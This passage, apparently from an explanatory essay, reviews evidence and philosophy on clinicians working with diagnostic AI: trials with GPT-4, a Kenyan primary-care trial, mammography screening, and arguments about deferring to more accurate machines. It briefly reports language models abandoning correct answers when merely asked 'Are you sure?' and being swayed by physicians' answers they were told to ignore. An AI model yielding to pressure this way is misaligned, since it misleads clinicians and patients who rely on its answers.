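The physicians' improvement with the model was statistically significant in both groups. The 75 percent baseline came from the first answers of the group that consulted the model afterwards, so that group's gain may include some benefit from a second look at each case. A second look cannot explain the score of the other group, which had the model's analysis from the start. Consulting the model raised the score for the decisions that matter most for care, the final diagnosis and next steps, in 52 cases and lowered it in 12, while most stayed the same.

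Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between physicians using the model and the model alone, and the model's score came from only 30 responses, so the trial does not establish which was better.

An earlier trial with the same cases and marking scheme had a more discouraging result. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians ordinary resources, and gave some of them a standard language model as well. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports that access to the model did not significantly improve their scores. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the median score was 74 percent for physicians with ordinary resources alone, 76 percent for those who also used GPT-4, and 92 percent for GPT-4 alone.

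Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the design of the collaboration, since the model alone performed about as well in both trials. That is plausible, but the share of physicians who had never used generative AI also fell, from 32 percent in the 2024 trial to 8 percent in the later one. Only a trial that randomly assigned physicians to the standard or the customised model could separate the effect of the design from that of experience.

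### Why a pair can do worse than its better member

The same pattern appears beyond these two trials. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 52 studies of clinicians working with and without software. The software often improved clinicians' performance, but the pair rarely achieved what the researchers call full complementarity, meaning better performance than either the clinician or the software alone. Hindustan Times reports that the average gain over unaided clinicians was seven percentage points and that fewer than half of the pairs outperformed both members. Because the studies used many different tasks and answer keys, the average is only a rough guide to the gain on any one task.

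Some invented numbers show how a pair can fall short. Suppose a clinician and a program each diagnose the same 100 cases:

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both right | 69 |
| Only the program right | 21 |
| Only the clinician right | 6 |
| Both wrong | 4 |

The program is right in 90 cases and the clinician in 75. If the clinician could always tell who was right, the pair would be right in 96. In practice the clinician sees only that the answers differ. In 21 cases only the program is right, and in 6 only the clinician is. Suppose the clinician accepts the program's answer in two-thirds of these 27 cases, but is no more likely to accept it when it is right than when it is wrong. The pair then gets 14 of the 21 and 2 of the 6. With the 69 cases that both get right, the total is 85, which is better than the clinician alone but worse than the program alone. To beat the program, the clinician would have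 to choose correctly in at least 22 of the 27 cases.

Pairing is therefore most useful when the two make different mistakes and the person choosing can recognise them. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, not all of them medical, fits this account. According to epocrates, collaboration improved results when people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. People who are good at a task are probably also good at noticing when advice about it is wrong. (A later section covers experiments that deliberately give clinicians wrong advice.)

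*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) disputes the pessimistic reading of those experiments. It re-analyses the 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and finds that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people can't learn which kinds of advice to distrust. The objection is a good one, but many clinicians don't get that feedback either. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home may never hear how the illness turned out, so a hospital that wants its staff to learn when the software is wrong has to arrange for them to hear what happened to their patients.

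The order of work also matters. Liu and colleagues found larger benefits when clinicians looked at the case and the software's output together than when one followed the other. Everett and colleagues found weaker evidence that order matters. Overall scores did not differ significantly between physicians who saw the model's analysis first and those who did not, but the first group scored 8.9 percent higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. However, physicians who see the analysis first may settle on the model's suggestion before thinking of their own.

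Having physicians answer first keeps their diagnoses independent of the model's, but their answers can then influence the model. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. When physicians entered their answers along with the case, all three of their diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the model had seen only the case. The answers influenced the model even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. A physician who takes the model's agreement as confirmation may therefore be counting one opinion twice, like the doctor whose own lactate order raises a patient's sepsis score.

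Another option is to combine the answers by a formula, as Meehl might have suggested, so nobody has to choose between them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found that pooled diagnoses from people and models were the most accurate. Pooling works when the sources make mistakes on different cases, because the others can then outvote the one that is wrong. It also changes the clinician's job from deciding on a diagnosis to contributing a vote.

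### Better diagnoses and patients' health

Patients benefit from a more accurate diagnosis only if it changes what happens to them, and researchers rarely check whether it does. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of effects on patients.

A large exception is the randomised trial that Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They ran it at 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult. The researchers assigned 52 officers to use a record system with a tool called AI Consult and 51 to use the same system without it. AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o, reads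 the notes as the officer types them and offers advice on diagnosis and treatment, which the officer may ignore.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool as without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, and an expert panel confirmed each case. It occurred in 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others.

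The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with it. The reversal may come from the uneven split of patients within clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 329 patients and those without it saw 24, while at another they saw 90 and 585. If failure was more common at clinics where the tool's users saw most of the patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted result was not statistically significant either, and was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

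The evidence that diagnosis improved is indirect. The experts judged written records without re-examining the patients, and the tool led officers to write fuller notes, which can make a diagnosis look better supported. The researchers found no improvement for particular conditions. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7 percent of the adults they assessed with the tool and 5.5 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But an earlier and larger study at the same company, Korom and colleagues' *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That study was not randomised, but it makes it more likely that diagnosis really improved.

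Even a real improvement in diagnosis may have little effect on treatment failure. As an invented example, suppose that clinicians misdiagnose 100 of every 1,000 patients and a tool corrects 16 of those errors. If half the corrections change the treatment, and a quarter of those changes prevent a failure, the tool prevents two failures per 1,000 patients. The Kenyan results are consistent with a benefit of that size, which the trial was too small to detect. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

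The trial also shows several reasons why better advice may not produce measurable benefits for patients. Officers fully followed the tool's most serious warnings in only about a fifth of the 1,000 cases that experts reviewed. Officers in both groups gave antibiotics to about three-quarters of patients with a fever, perhaps because the habit is so strong. Penda's clinics already audited their staff's work, which left less room for improvement, and 14 days may be too short for some benefits to appear.

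Michigan Public (2026) describes a case whose benefit a 14-day trial might miss. Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, says AI Consult led her to find a heart murmur in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment, and the child may need surgery. Finding the defect could matter a great deal over the child's life without changing the child's health two weeks later.

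### Breast screening

In mammography, accuracy is more closely linked to health, because a cancer that screening misses is often found later. The largest randomised evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas for them. The trial therefore compared radiologists using software with pairs of radiologists, and did not test the software alone.

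The main outcome was interval cancer, a breast cancer that screening misses and doctors diagnose either before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Specificity | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced fewer missed cancers, but the result did not prove a reduction. The interval-cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI support, with a plausible range from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. This met the standard the researchers had set beforehand for accepting AI support as no worse, which was to rule out a 20 percent increase. The finding is still valuable because the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

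The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. At 6.4, sensitivity would have risen to about 78 percent even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. Some cancers found by screening grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. The AI group had fewer large and invasive interval cancers, which is encouraging, but the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

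*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from England's National Health Service. The software's sensitivity was 54 percent and the first radiologist's was 44 percent. Both figures are far below the Swedish ones, partly because the researchers counted cancers diagnosed over the following 39 months, many of which may have been invisible or absent when the mammograms were taken. When the researchers ran the system on new cases at 12 sites, they found that its threshold needed adjusting.

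In the other study, which was not randomised, radiologists did not read the mammograms that software classed as low risk. According to the Institut national du cancer (2026), France's cancer agency, this cut their workload by 63.6 percent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also led to nearly 15 percent more women being called back for further tests, a larger increase than the researchers had been prepared to accept. Leaving more of the reading to the software saved more work than in MASAI, but led to more recalls.

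*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work up to 2025, noted that only one randomised trial, of one system in one country, had shown increased detection. England began a much larger trial in November 2026, due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

### What written cases leave out

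A mammogram contains everything that the radiologist and the software are asked to judge, while a written case, or vignette, contains only what an earlier clinician learned and thought worth recording. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial treated history-taking, physical examination and the choice of tests as already done. They also suggest that the format may favour language models, whose training texts often include cases written in the same style.

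A vignette might describe the woman with a fluttering heart from the first section as having "intermittent palpitations, twice weekly, lasting ten minutes, without syncope" (fainting). She may have told the doctor only that she had been feeling a bit odd. The doctor had to ask what she meant, work out that she was describing her heartbeat and not breathlessness, and help her remember how often it happened. Someone also had to ask about fainting, because she might not have thought to mention it. Most of this work is done before a physician or a model receives the vignette, so their scores don't reflect how well they would do it.

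A model can misinterpret what a patient said even when the case is clearly written. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, one vignette described a patient who felt feverish but whose temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold for a fever. The model treated the reported symptom as a measured sign and stated that the patient had a fever, then corrected the error when the physician objected. The physician could catch the mistake because the vignette gave both facts, whereas in a clinic someone first has to ask how the patient feels and take the temperature.

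MIRA's simulation goes further than a vignette because the system has to ask questions to get information. But the "patient" was another AI agent, which answered from documented histories, as Nature Asia explains. Such an agent can repeat only what a real patient told a clinician who wrote it down. It doesn't hold back an embarrassing symptom until it trusts the questioner, and it can't supply a detail that the first clinician failed to ask about. The Kenyan trial did involve real patients, but AI Consult worked from the officers' notes, so if an officer never asked about a symptom, the tool usually had nothing to correct. To test how well a machine elicits testimony, researchers would have to let it and a clinician separately interview the same real patients, and compare what each learned with a diagnosis established later.

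## When a clinician should defer to a more accurate machine

Suppose a hospital has good evidence that a program diagnoses a certain disease more accurately than its doctors do. One of those doctors examines a patient and concludes that the disease is absent, but the program's answer is that it is present. To defer is to adopt another source's conclusion in place of one's own, and there is a short argument that the doctor should do so:

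1. The machine is more accurate than the clinician on this kind of case.
2. The clinician cannot tell when the machine is wrong.
3. One should follow the more accurate source.
4. Therefore the clinician should adopt the machine's answer.

Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch have defended a version of this argument, according to *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026). Bjerring and Busch hold that clinicians who meet their epistemic obligations will align their verdicts with those of a superior system, but worry that patient-centred medicine will suffer. Few physicians seem ready to accept the argument's conclusion. The survey *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice* asked physicians what to do if a more accurate AI system disagreed with physicians. Of the 160 who answered, 18 favoured the AI's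 opinion, 29 favoured the physicians', and 108 wanted a third opinion.

### What the premises assume

A program's accuracy is an average over the patients in a test. Suppose a program is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, but for only 63 of the 100 who have had lung surgery. If doctors are right 80 percent of the time in both groups, the program is more accurate than doctors for most patients but less accurate for those who have had the surgery. Showing that a program is more accurate for a particular patient therefore requires evidence from similar patients, and few studies are large enough to provide it for every group. The comparison must also reflect doctors' working conditions, which tests on written cases do not.

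The argument for deference assumes that clinicians cannot tell when the machine is wrong, which is roughly true of a single output. They usually cannot follow how the program reached its answer (a later section discusses explanations), but they can check whether it used the right patient's scan, for example, or whether it was ever tested on children. Asking the machine to reconsider is a poor check. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites an evaluation of ten language models in which asking "Are you sure?", with no new clinical information, lowered overall accuracy, because the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. The paper recommends comparing the output with the history, the examination and other findings. Clinicians can therefore catch some errors, but the argument for deference still holds if they catch too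 few to make up for the correct answers they wrongly reject.

The case for deferring to a more accurate machine is strong when the question is purely factual and the machine's and clinician's answers are the only evidence available. It is weaker when the clinician has further evidence, or when the accuracy measure gives a missed cancer and a false alarm equal weight.

### A machine right nine times in ten

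An invented example shows how much a disagreement should count. A machine gives a yes-or-no diagnosis and is right 90 percent of the time. A clinician is right 80 percent of the time. Their errors are independent, so the clinician is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the machine gets wrong than on any others. Among 1,000 patients:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 720 | 180 |
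| Machine wrong | 80 | 20 |

The clinician's and the machine's answers differ for 260 patients. Only two answers are possible, so one of them must be right each time, and the machine's is right for 180 of the 260 (69 percent). The answers match for the other 740 patients and are right for 720 of them (97 percent).

A clinician who always adopts the machine's answer is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, while one who defers in half of the disagreements, without being able to tell when the machine is right, is right for only 850. Avoiding that loss is the main reason to defer. But the machine is right in only 69 percent of disagreements, compared with 90 percent of all cases, so a clinician who has reached a different conclusion should be less confident in the machine's answer than its overall record would suggest.

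The 69 percent is an average over two kinds of disagreement, and for an uncommon disease the machine is right far more often in one kind than in the other. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, and that the machine and the clinician are each as accurate on sick patients as on healthy ones. The machine diagnoses the disease and the clinician rules it out in 90 patients, of whom only 18 are sick. The machine rules it out and the clinician diagnoses it in 170, of whom 162 are healthy. When the clinician disagrees, the machine's positive diagnosis is wrong four times in five because most patients don't have the disease, the same base-rate effect that makes many alerts from a good watch false. In such a case the doctor should order another test, if a good one exists, rather than accept or dismiss the diagnosis.

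The calculation changes again if the machine and the clinician tend to make the same mistakes, as they may when the machine learned from doctors' diagnoses. The next table keeps the accuracies at 90 and 80 percent and varies only how often both are wrong about the same case.

| Patients for whom both are wrong, per 1,000 | Machine right when answers differ | Answer right when they match |
|---|---|---|
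| 0 | 67 percent | 100 percent |
| 20 (independent errors) | 69 percent | 97 percent |
| 60 | 78 percent | 93 percent |
| 100 | 100 percent | 89 percent |

As the clinician's and the machine's errors overlap more, the case for deferring to the machine when they disagree gets stronger, but their agreement becomes less reassuring. In the bottom row, the clinician is wrong whenever the machine is, so the clinician's opinion can never correct the machine's. A hospital could measure the overlap by recording both answers separately and comparing them with later biopsies or follow-up, but it could not infer the overlap from the machine's accuracy alone.

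### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers discuss the same problem as a question about epistemic authority, the standing of a source whose word gives others good reason to believe it. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applied to belief an idea that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz had developed about authorities that tell people what to do. Raz argued that an authority's directive replaces the reasons a person would otherwise have acted on, because people who obey a better-informed authority only when they already agree with it gain nothing from its knowledge. On Zagzebski's pre-emption view, the fact that an authority believes something likewise replaces one's own reasons for and against believing it, rather than being added to them.

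In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) describes what pre-emption would mean for software and then argues against it. The main support for pre-emption is the track-record argument that if a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own evidence with its answer will tend to make you less accurate than accepting its answer alone. For example, the clinician who defers half the time diagnoses 850 patients correctly instead of 900.

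On the total-evidence view, which Lange prefers, the machine's answer is a strong reason that clinicians weigh along with their own. In the example with 260 disagreements, both views can lead to the same diagnosis and differ only in how sure the clinician should be. Under strict pre-emption, the clinician should be 90 percent confident in the machine's answer, whatever the clinician thought before. Under the total-evidence view, that confidence should be 97 percent when the two answers match and 69 percent when they differ. If a treatment is dangerous enough that a clinician wants to be 80 percent sure before starting it, then after a disagreement the clinician should treat under strict pre-emption but investigate further under the total-evidence view.

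Two readers of one scan can make different mistakes, so a clinician's agreement with the machine can be further evidence even though both used the same image. A defender of pre-emption may reply that counting both readings counts the scan twice. This would be right if the clinician and the machine drew the same conclusion from the same features. How far their errors overlap therefore matters more than whether they share data.

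Weighing the machine's diagnosis against their own can also help clinicians diagnose better, if they know when they are likely to be right. Suppose a clinician feels sure about half the patients and is right for 95 percent of them, but feels unsure about the rest and is right for 65 percent. The machine is right for 90 percent of the patients in each half. A clinician who trusts their own judgement when sure, and the machine otherwise, will be right for 925 patients in 1,000, compared with the machine's 900. But if clinicians are right only 85 percent of the time when they feel sure, they will be right for only 875 patients this way, and would do better to defer every time. The track-record argument for deferring is therefore strongest when clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy, which a hospital can test.

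Lange also objects to pre-emption on grounds that do not depend on these numbers. A machine may lack a fact that the clinician has, and its good record encourages users to assume that it has taken everything into account. Its output shows none of the hesitation or inconsistency that would warn them about an unreliable colleague. And doctors who drop their own reasoning for an unexplained output have no reasons left to examine. These are good grounds for caution about which machines to treat as authorities, but they less clearly count against pre-emption once a machine has earned that status, since someone who accepts pre-emption can also insist on a demanding test first.

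The rule Lange arrives at is to defer to a recognised authority unless one of four exceptions applies:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none applies, the clinician defers despite any contrary opinion about the same scan. In practice this is closer to pre-emption than the name "total evidence" implies. Much also depends on what counts as "comparably reliable". If 80 percent is comparable to 90, every disagreement in the example suspends deference. Otherwise, none does on that ground. Lange concedes that few current systems would qualify as authorities, and considers narrow medical imaging software with rigorous clinical validation among the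 closest.

He also claims that weighing maintains clinicians' skills, because they have to remain able to spot the exceptions. That is a reason to make clinicians practise diagnosis, but it does not show that their diagnoses should affect patients' care, because they could practise by recording diagnoses that are not used.

Some philosophers doubt that a machine can be an authority. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that machines cannot be held to account for their outputs, so those outputs can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) defends the opposite view against another critic, Boisseau. It argues that a system can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. For a doctor deciding what to believe,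 the dispute may matter less than it seems, because a thermometer reading is good reason to believe a patient has a fever even though the thermometer cannot vouch for it. The dispute matters more for who must answer to the patient, which a later section covers.

### The broken leg

Paul Meehl's comparisons of experts with formulas favoured the formulas, but he also gave the best-known example of when to ignore one. In his example, an equation gives a 90 percent probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the equation. The professor almost certainly won't go, but the equation has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data behind it.

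A clinician has good reason to overrule a generally more accurate machine when they know a fact that is easy to verify, nearly decides the matter alone, and was unavailable to the machine. For example, when a patient brushes their teeth, the movement can make the trace on a heart monitor resemble ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. A nurse who sees the toothbrush and feels a steady pulse knows that the alarm is false, however accurate the monitor is in general. A doctor's impression that a patient "looks too well to have sepsis" meets these conditions less well. The doctor may be right to notice it, but how well a patient looks is a matter of opinion, many septic patients look well early on, and the patient's recorded vital signs may already reflect part of what the doctor sees.

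In their 1989 article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied that clinicians see broken legs too often. When researchers gave clinicians a formula's conclusion and let them depart from it, the clinicians generally made more changes for the worse than for the better. The 90/80 example shows how easily this can happen. The machine is wrong about 100 patients in 1,000. If the clinician knows a decisive fact about 10 of those and corrects them all, the number of right answers rises from 900 to 910. But if the clinician also overrides the machine in 30 cases where it was right, the total falls to 880. The clinician would remember the 10 successes and might never learn about most of the 30 mistakes.

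Meehl's example therefore supports letting a doctor override the machine only in narrow circumstances. Lange's exception for new evidence is looser, since a doctor can find it plausible that an opaque system overlooked almost anything. A stricter rule would require the doctor to name the missing fact, confirm that the system did not receive it, and explain why it outweighs everything the system did receive. Another remedy, which Lange suggests, is to give the system the new fact and request an updated assessment. With a language model this takes seconds, though a model that changes its answer whenever someone challenges it may do so even if the new fact does not justify the change. This remedy does not work for a classifier whose only input is an image.

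### Disagreement with a peer, and second opinions

If the machine and the clinician are instead equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either one's answer. Philosophers call this peer disagreement. According to the equal-weight view, people who learn that a peer disagrees should become less confident in their own answer, while the steadfast view allows them to remain as confident as before.

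Pozzi and colleagues describe how the philosopher Thomas Grote and the machine-learning researcher Philipp Berens applied this to medicine. In their example, a dermatologist and an algorithm classify a skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. The dermatologist doesn't know how the algorithm reached its answer, and so has trouble deciding how much weight to give it. Grote and Berens tentatively conclude that deferring would be reasonable, since the algorithm probably learned from the opinions of several experts. That is a good reason to think it more reliable than one ordinary doctor, but also a reason to expect it to repeat any mistakes those experts shared.

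Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, deny that a diagnostic system can be a doctor's peer. When two doctors disagree, each can give reasons and challenge the other's, and the final diagnosis should explain why one opinion prevailed. If a system gives only a result, the responsible physician must either accept a conclusion they cannot confirm or reject it without being able to explain why. Kempt and Nagel therefore propose a "rule of disagreement". If the system confirms the physician's diagnosis, no further step is needed. If it departs too far from that diagnosis, the physician asks a second human. Language models can now give arguments for a doctor to examine, which weakens the claim that machines offer no reasons, although those arguments may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

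Under this rule, a second physician, also right 80 percent of the time, sees the 260 of the 1,000 patients on whom the first physician and the machine disagree, and chooses between the two diagnoses. If this physician's errors are independent of the others', the final diagnosis is right for 928 patients, compared with 900 for the machine alone. This requires a second consultation for about a quarter of patients.

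However, two physicians with similar training may tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the second is right for only half of the patients whom the first gets wrong, and for seven in eight of those whom the first gets right, so that the second is still right 80 percent of the time overall. The rule then gets 880 patients right, fewer than if everyone had deferred to the machine. The rule works best when the second physician has different expertise and doesn't know what the first concluded.

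Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, object that the burden of proof should be symmetrical, so a physician needs to justify a diagnosis whether or not it matches the machine's. The example supports their objection. With independent errors, 20 of the 740 matching answers are wrong, and with fully shared errors, 100 of 900 are. Under the rule of disagreement, none of these patients sees a second physician. A hospital could have a second physician check a small random sample of matching answers, which would also show how far the physician's and machine's errors overlap.

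In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel also acknowledge that a physician who looks at the system's diagnosis first could fit their own to it. The two diagnoses would then agree, but the patient would lose the second opinion. The paper suggests either restricting the software to respond only after the physician has entered a diagnosis, or relying on physicians' ethics. The software restriction seems safer on a busy ward.

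The two opinions can also be combined numerically. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a "peer model" that adds the clinician's probabilities for each diagnosis to the algorithm's and rescales the results to total 100 percent, which amounts to averaging them. If half the patients in the 90/80 example have the disease, the probability of disease is 90 percent based only on a yes from the machine and 20 percent based only on a no from the clinician. The average is 55 percent, but the correct figure is 69 percent if their errors are independent. When both answers are yes, the average is 85 percent and the correct figure, on the same assumption, is 97 percent. Averaging gives too little weight to the more accurate source and leaves out the extra support that agreement provides, but it is less likely to produce false certainty when the two tend to make the same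 errors.

### Value choices inside a diagnosis

Pozzi and colleagues argue that all these approaches can misdescribe what a disagreement is about. In their hypothetical case, a 75-year-old with a history of stomach or bowel bleeding and chronic kidney disease has a small clot in the lung. A well-validated system recommends a full dose of an anticoagulant, but Dr. Parker, an experienced doctor, prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment. The patient has had bad experiences with anticoagulants and fears bleeding. The evidence on small clots is mixed, and guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

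The system's diagnosis of a clot matches Dr. Parker's, but their treatment recommendations differ. Part of the difference is how to weigh a bleed against a worsening clot, and the system's record in finding clots has no bearing on that. Pozzi and colleagues add that accuracy is a less suitable measure for treatment recommendations than for diagnoses, and that the doctor and the system may both be wrong or both be partly right. A second doctor might have useful experience of similar patients, but would have no more authority than Dr. Parker over how much this patient should fear bleeding.

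In 2019, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall used IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments, to argue that ranking treatments by how long patients are likely to live assumes that longer life is the goal, when some patients would accept a shorter life with less suffering. She warned of a return to paternalism, with the computer's ranking replacing the doctor's opinion about what is best for the patient. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* repeats the concern. McDougall proposed designing systems that take the patient's values as an input.

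Ezio Di Nucci, another philosopher, replied that she had confused advice with decisions. A ranking by survival is evidence about survival, and the doctor and patient remain free to choose something else. He added that learning from large amounts of data could make medicine more personal. His reply works well for a program that labels its ranking as a forecast of survival, but less well for one that simply outputs "recommended", because the patient may not realise that the recommendation rests on a goal they do not share.

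Diagnosis may look safer from this objection than treatment, but a yes-or-no answer also contains a choice about which errors to risk. If a program estimates a 30 percent chance of disease, someone has to decide whether that counts as a positive. Ignoring other costs, a positive answer makes sense when

probability of disease > harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

If a missed diagnosis and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold for diagnosing a disease is a probability of 50 percent. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10 percent. A patient whose probability falls between the two would get a negative answer under the first threshold and a positive one under the second. A clinician and a machine could therefore assign the same probability and still give opposite diagnoses.

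Overall accuracy hides this choice because it counts every error equally. Here are two settings of one invented program, used on 1,000 patients of whom 100 have a disease:

| | Strict setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients missed | 40 | 5 |
| False alarms | 27 | 108 |
| Accuracy | 93.3 percent | 88.7 percent |

The lenient setting does less harm overall than the strict one if a miss is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and most people would probably say that it is for a treatable cancer. Yet anyone who follows the more accurate source should prefer the strict setting. A doctor who calls back more patients than the program recommends may be making a different trade-off, and will look less accurate as a result.

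Defining the disease involves similar choices. If the cardiologists in the Fitbit study had required more than 30 seconds of irregular rhythm, some of the people they diagnosed would have counted as healthy. According to *A Relational Framework*, a language model prompted from an insurer's viewpoint may also favour different outcomes from one prompted from a patient's, even if the clinical facts are the same.

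None of this shows that the doctor's values should prevail. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* reports a survey that asked what should happen when a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm differ over treatment. Of the students, 82.5 percent agreed that the physician's judgement should be followed, 8.4 percent that the algorithm's should, and 30.5 percent that the patient should choose between them. If the dispute is factual, the students' reluctance to let patients choose is reasonable. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that it is unfair to ask patients to arbitrate between two authorities when they cannot assess either. A patient with a clot in the lung cannot settle what the scan shows, but can say whether another bleed would be worse than the risk of leaving the clot untreated.

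Deference to more accurate software is easier to justify when it reports a probability without setting the threshold for action. A doctor can then accept an estimated 30 percent chance of disease and discuss with the patient what level of risk calls for a biopsy. In a screening programme, thousands of people get a result before anyone has spoken to them, so the organisers have to set one threshold for everybody and explain how they weighed missed disease against false alarms.

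## How clinicians rely on machine advice too much or too little

Clinicians rely on software appropriately when they follow its right advice and reject its wrong advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Hospitals that have a clinician check the software's output assume that the clinician can tell right advice from wrong, but AHRQ warns that people do not always review such output effectively or consistently.

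How often clinicians accept advice is a poor measure of whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose a program gives 100 pieces of advice, 90 of them right, and two doctors each accept 90. The first may accept exactly the 90 that are right, while the second, choosing at random, will typically accept 81 that are right and 9 that are wrong, and reject 9 that are right. To tell these doctors apart, researchers need cases in which they know the advice is wrong, so in many experiments they plant errors.

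### Automation bias, anchoring and dismissal

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice with less scrutiny than it deserves. It can lead a radiologist to act on a false mark on a scan, or to overlook a tumour that the software didn't mark. Anchoring means giving too much weight to whatever one sees first, whether a program's output, a referral letter or one's own first impression. Unwarranted dismissal means rejecting correct advice without good reason, perhaps because the clinician has anchored on a different diagnosis or distrusts software in general.

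Researchers need different comparisons to detect automation bias, anchoring and dismissal. To detect automation bias, they can present the same advice as coming from a machine or from a person. To detect anchoring, they can show the advice before or after clinicians have formed an opinion. To measure dismissal, they can count how often clinicians reject correct advice when their own answer is wrong.

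Physicians may have gained so little from GPT-4 in the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues partly because they dismissed its advice. The researchers proposed that physicians had rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, anchored on their own early diagnoses or written poor prompts. Sánchez notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) that the trial tested none of these explanations. The clinical officers in the Kenyan trial often did not fully follow the tool's most serious warnings, but this was under-reliance only when the warnings were right.

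People may not notice whether advice has helped or harmed them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 medical students rank the possible diagnoses for a case, consult a chatbot and rank them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so these ratings did not show whether it had helped.

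### Experiments with planted errors

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each one, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. They made the first 10 correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

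| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

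Missing marks can mislead readers too. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in England's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without software that marked suspicious areas. For cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71 percent when they worked unaided and 39 percent when they used the software. The study was small and included unusually many software errors, but the missing marks probably did harm, given how much better the readers did unaided.

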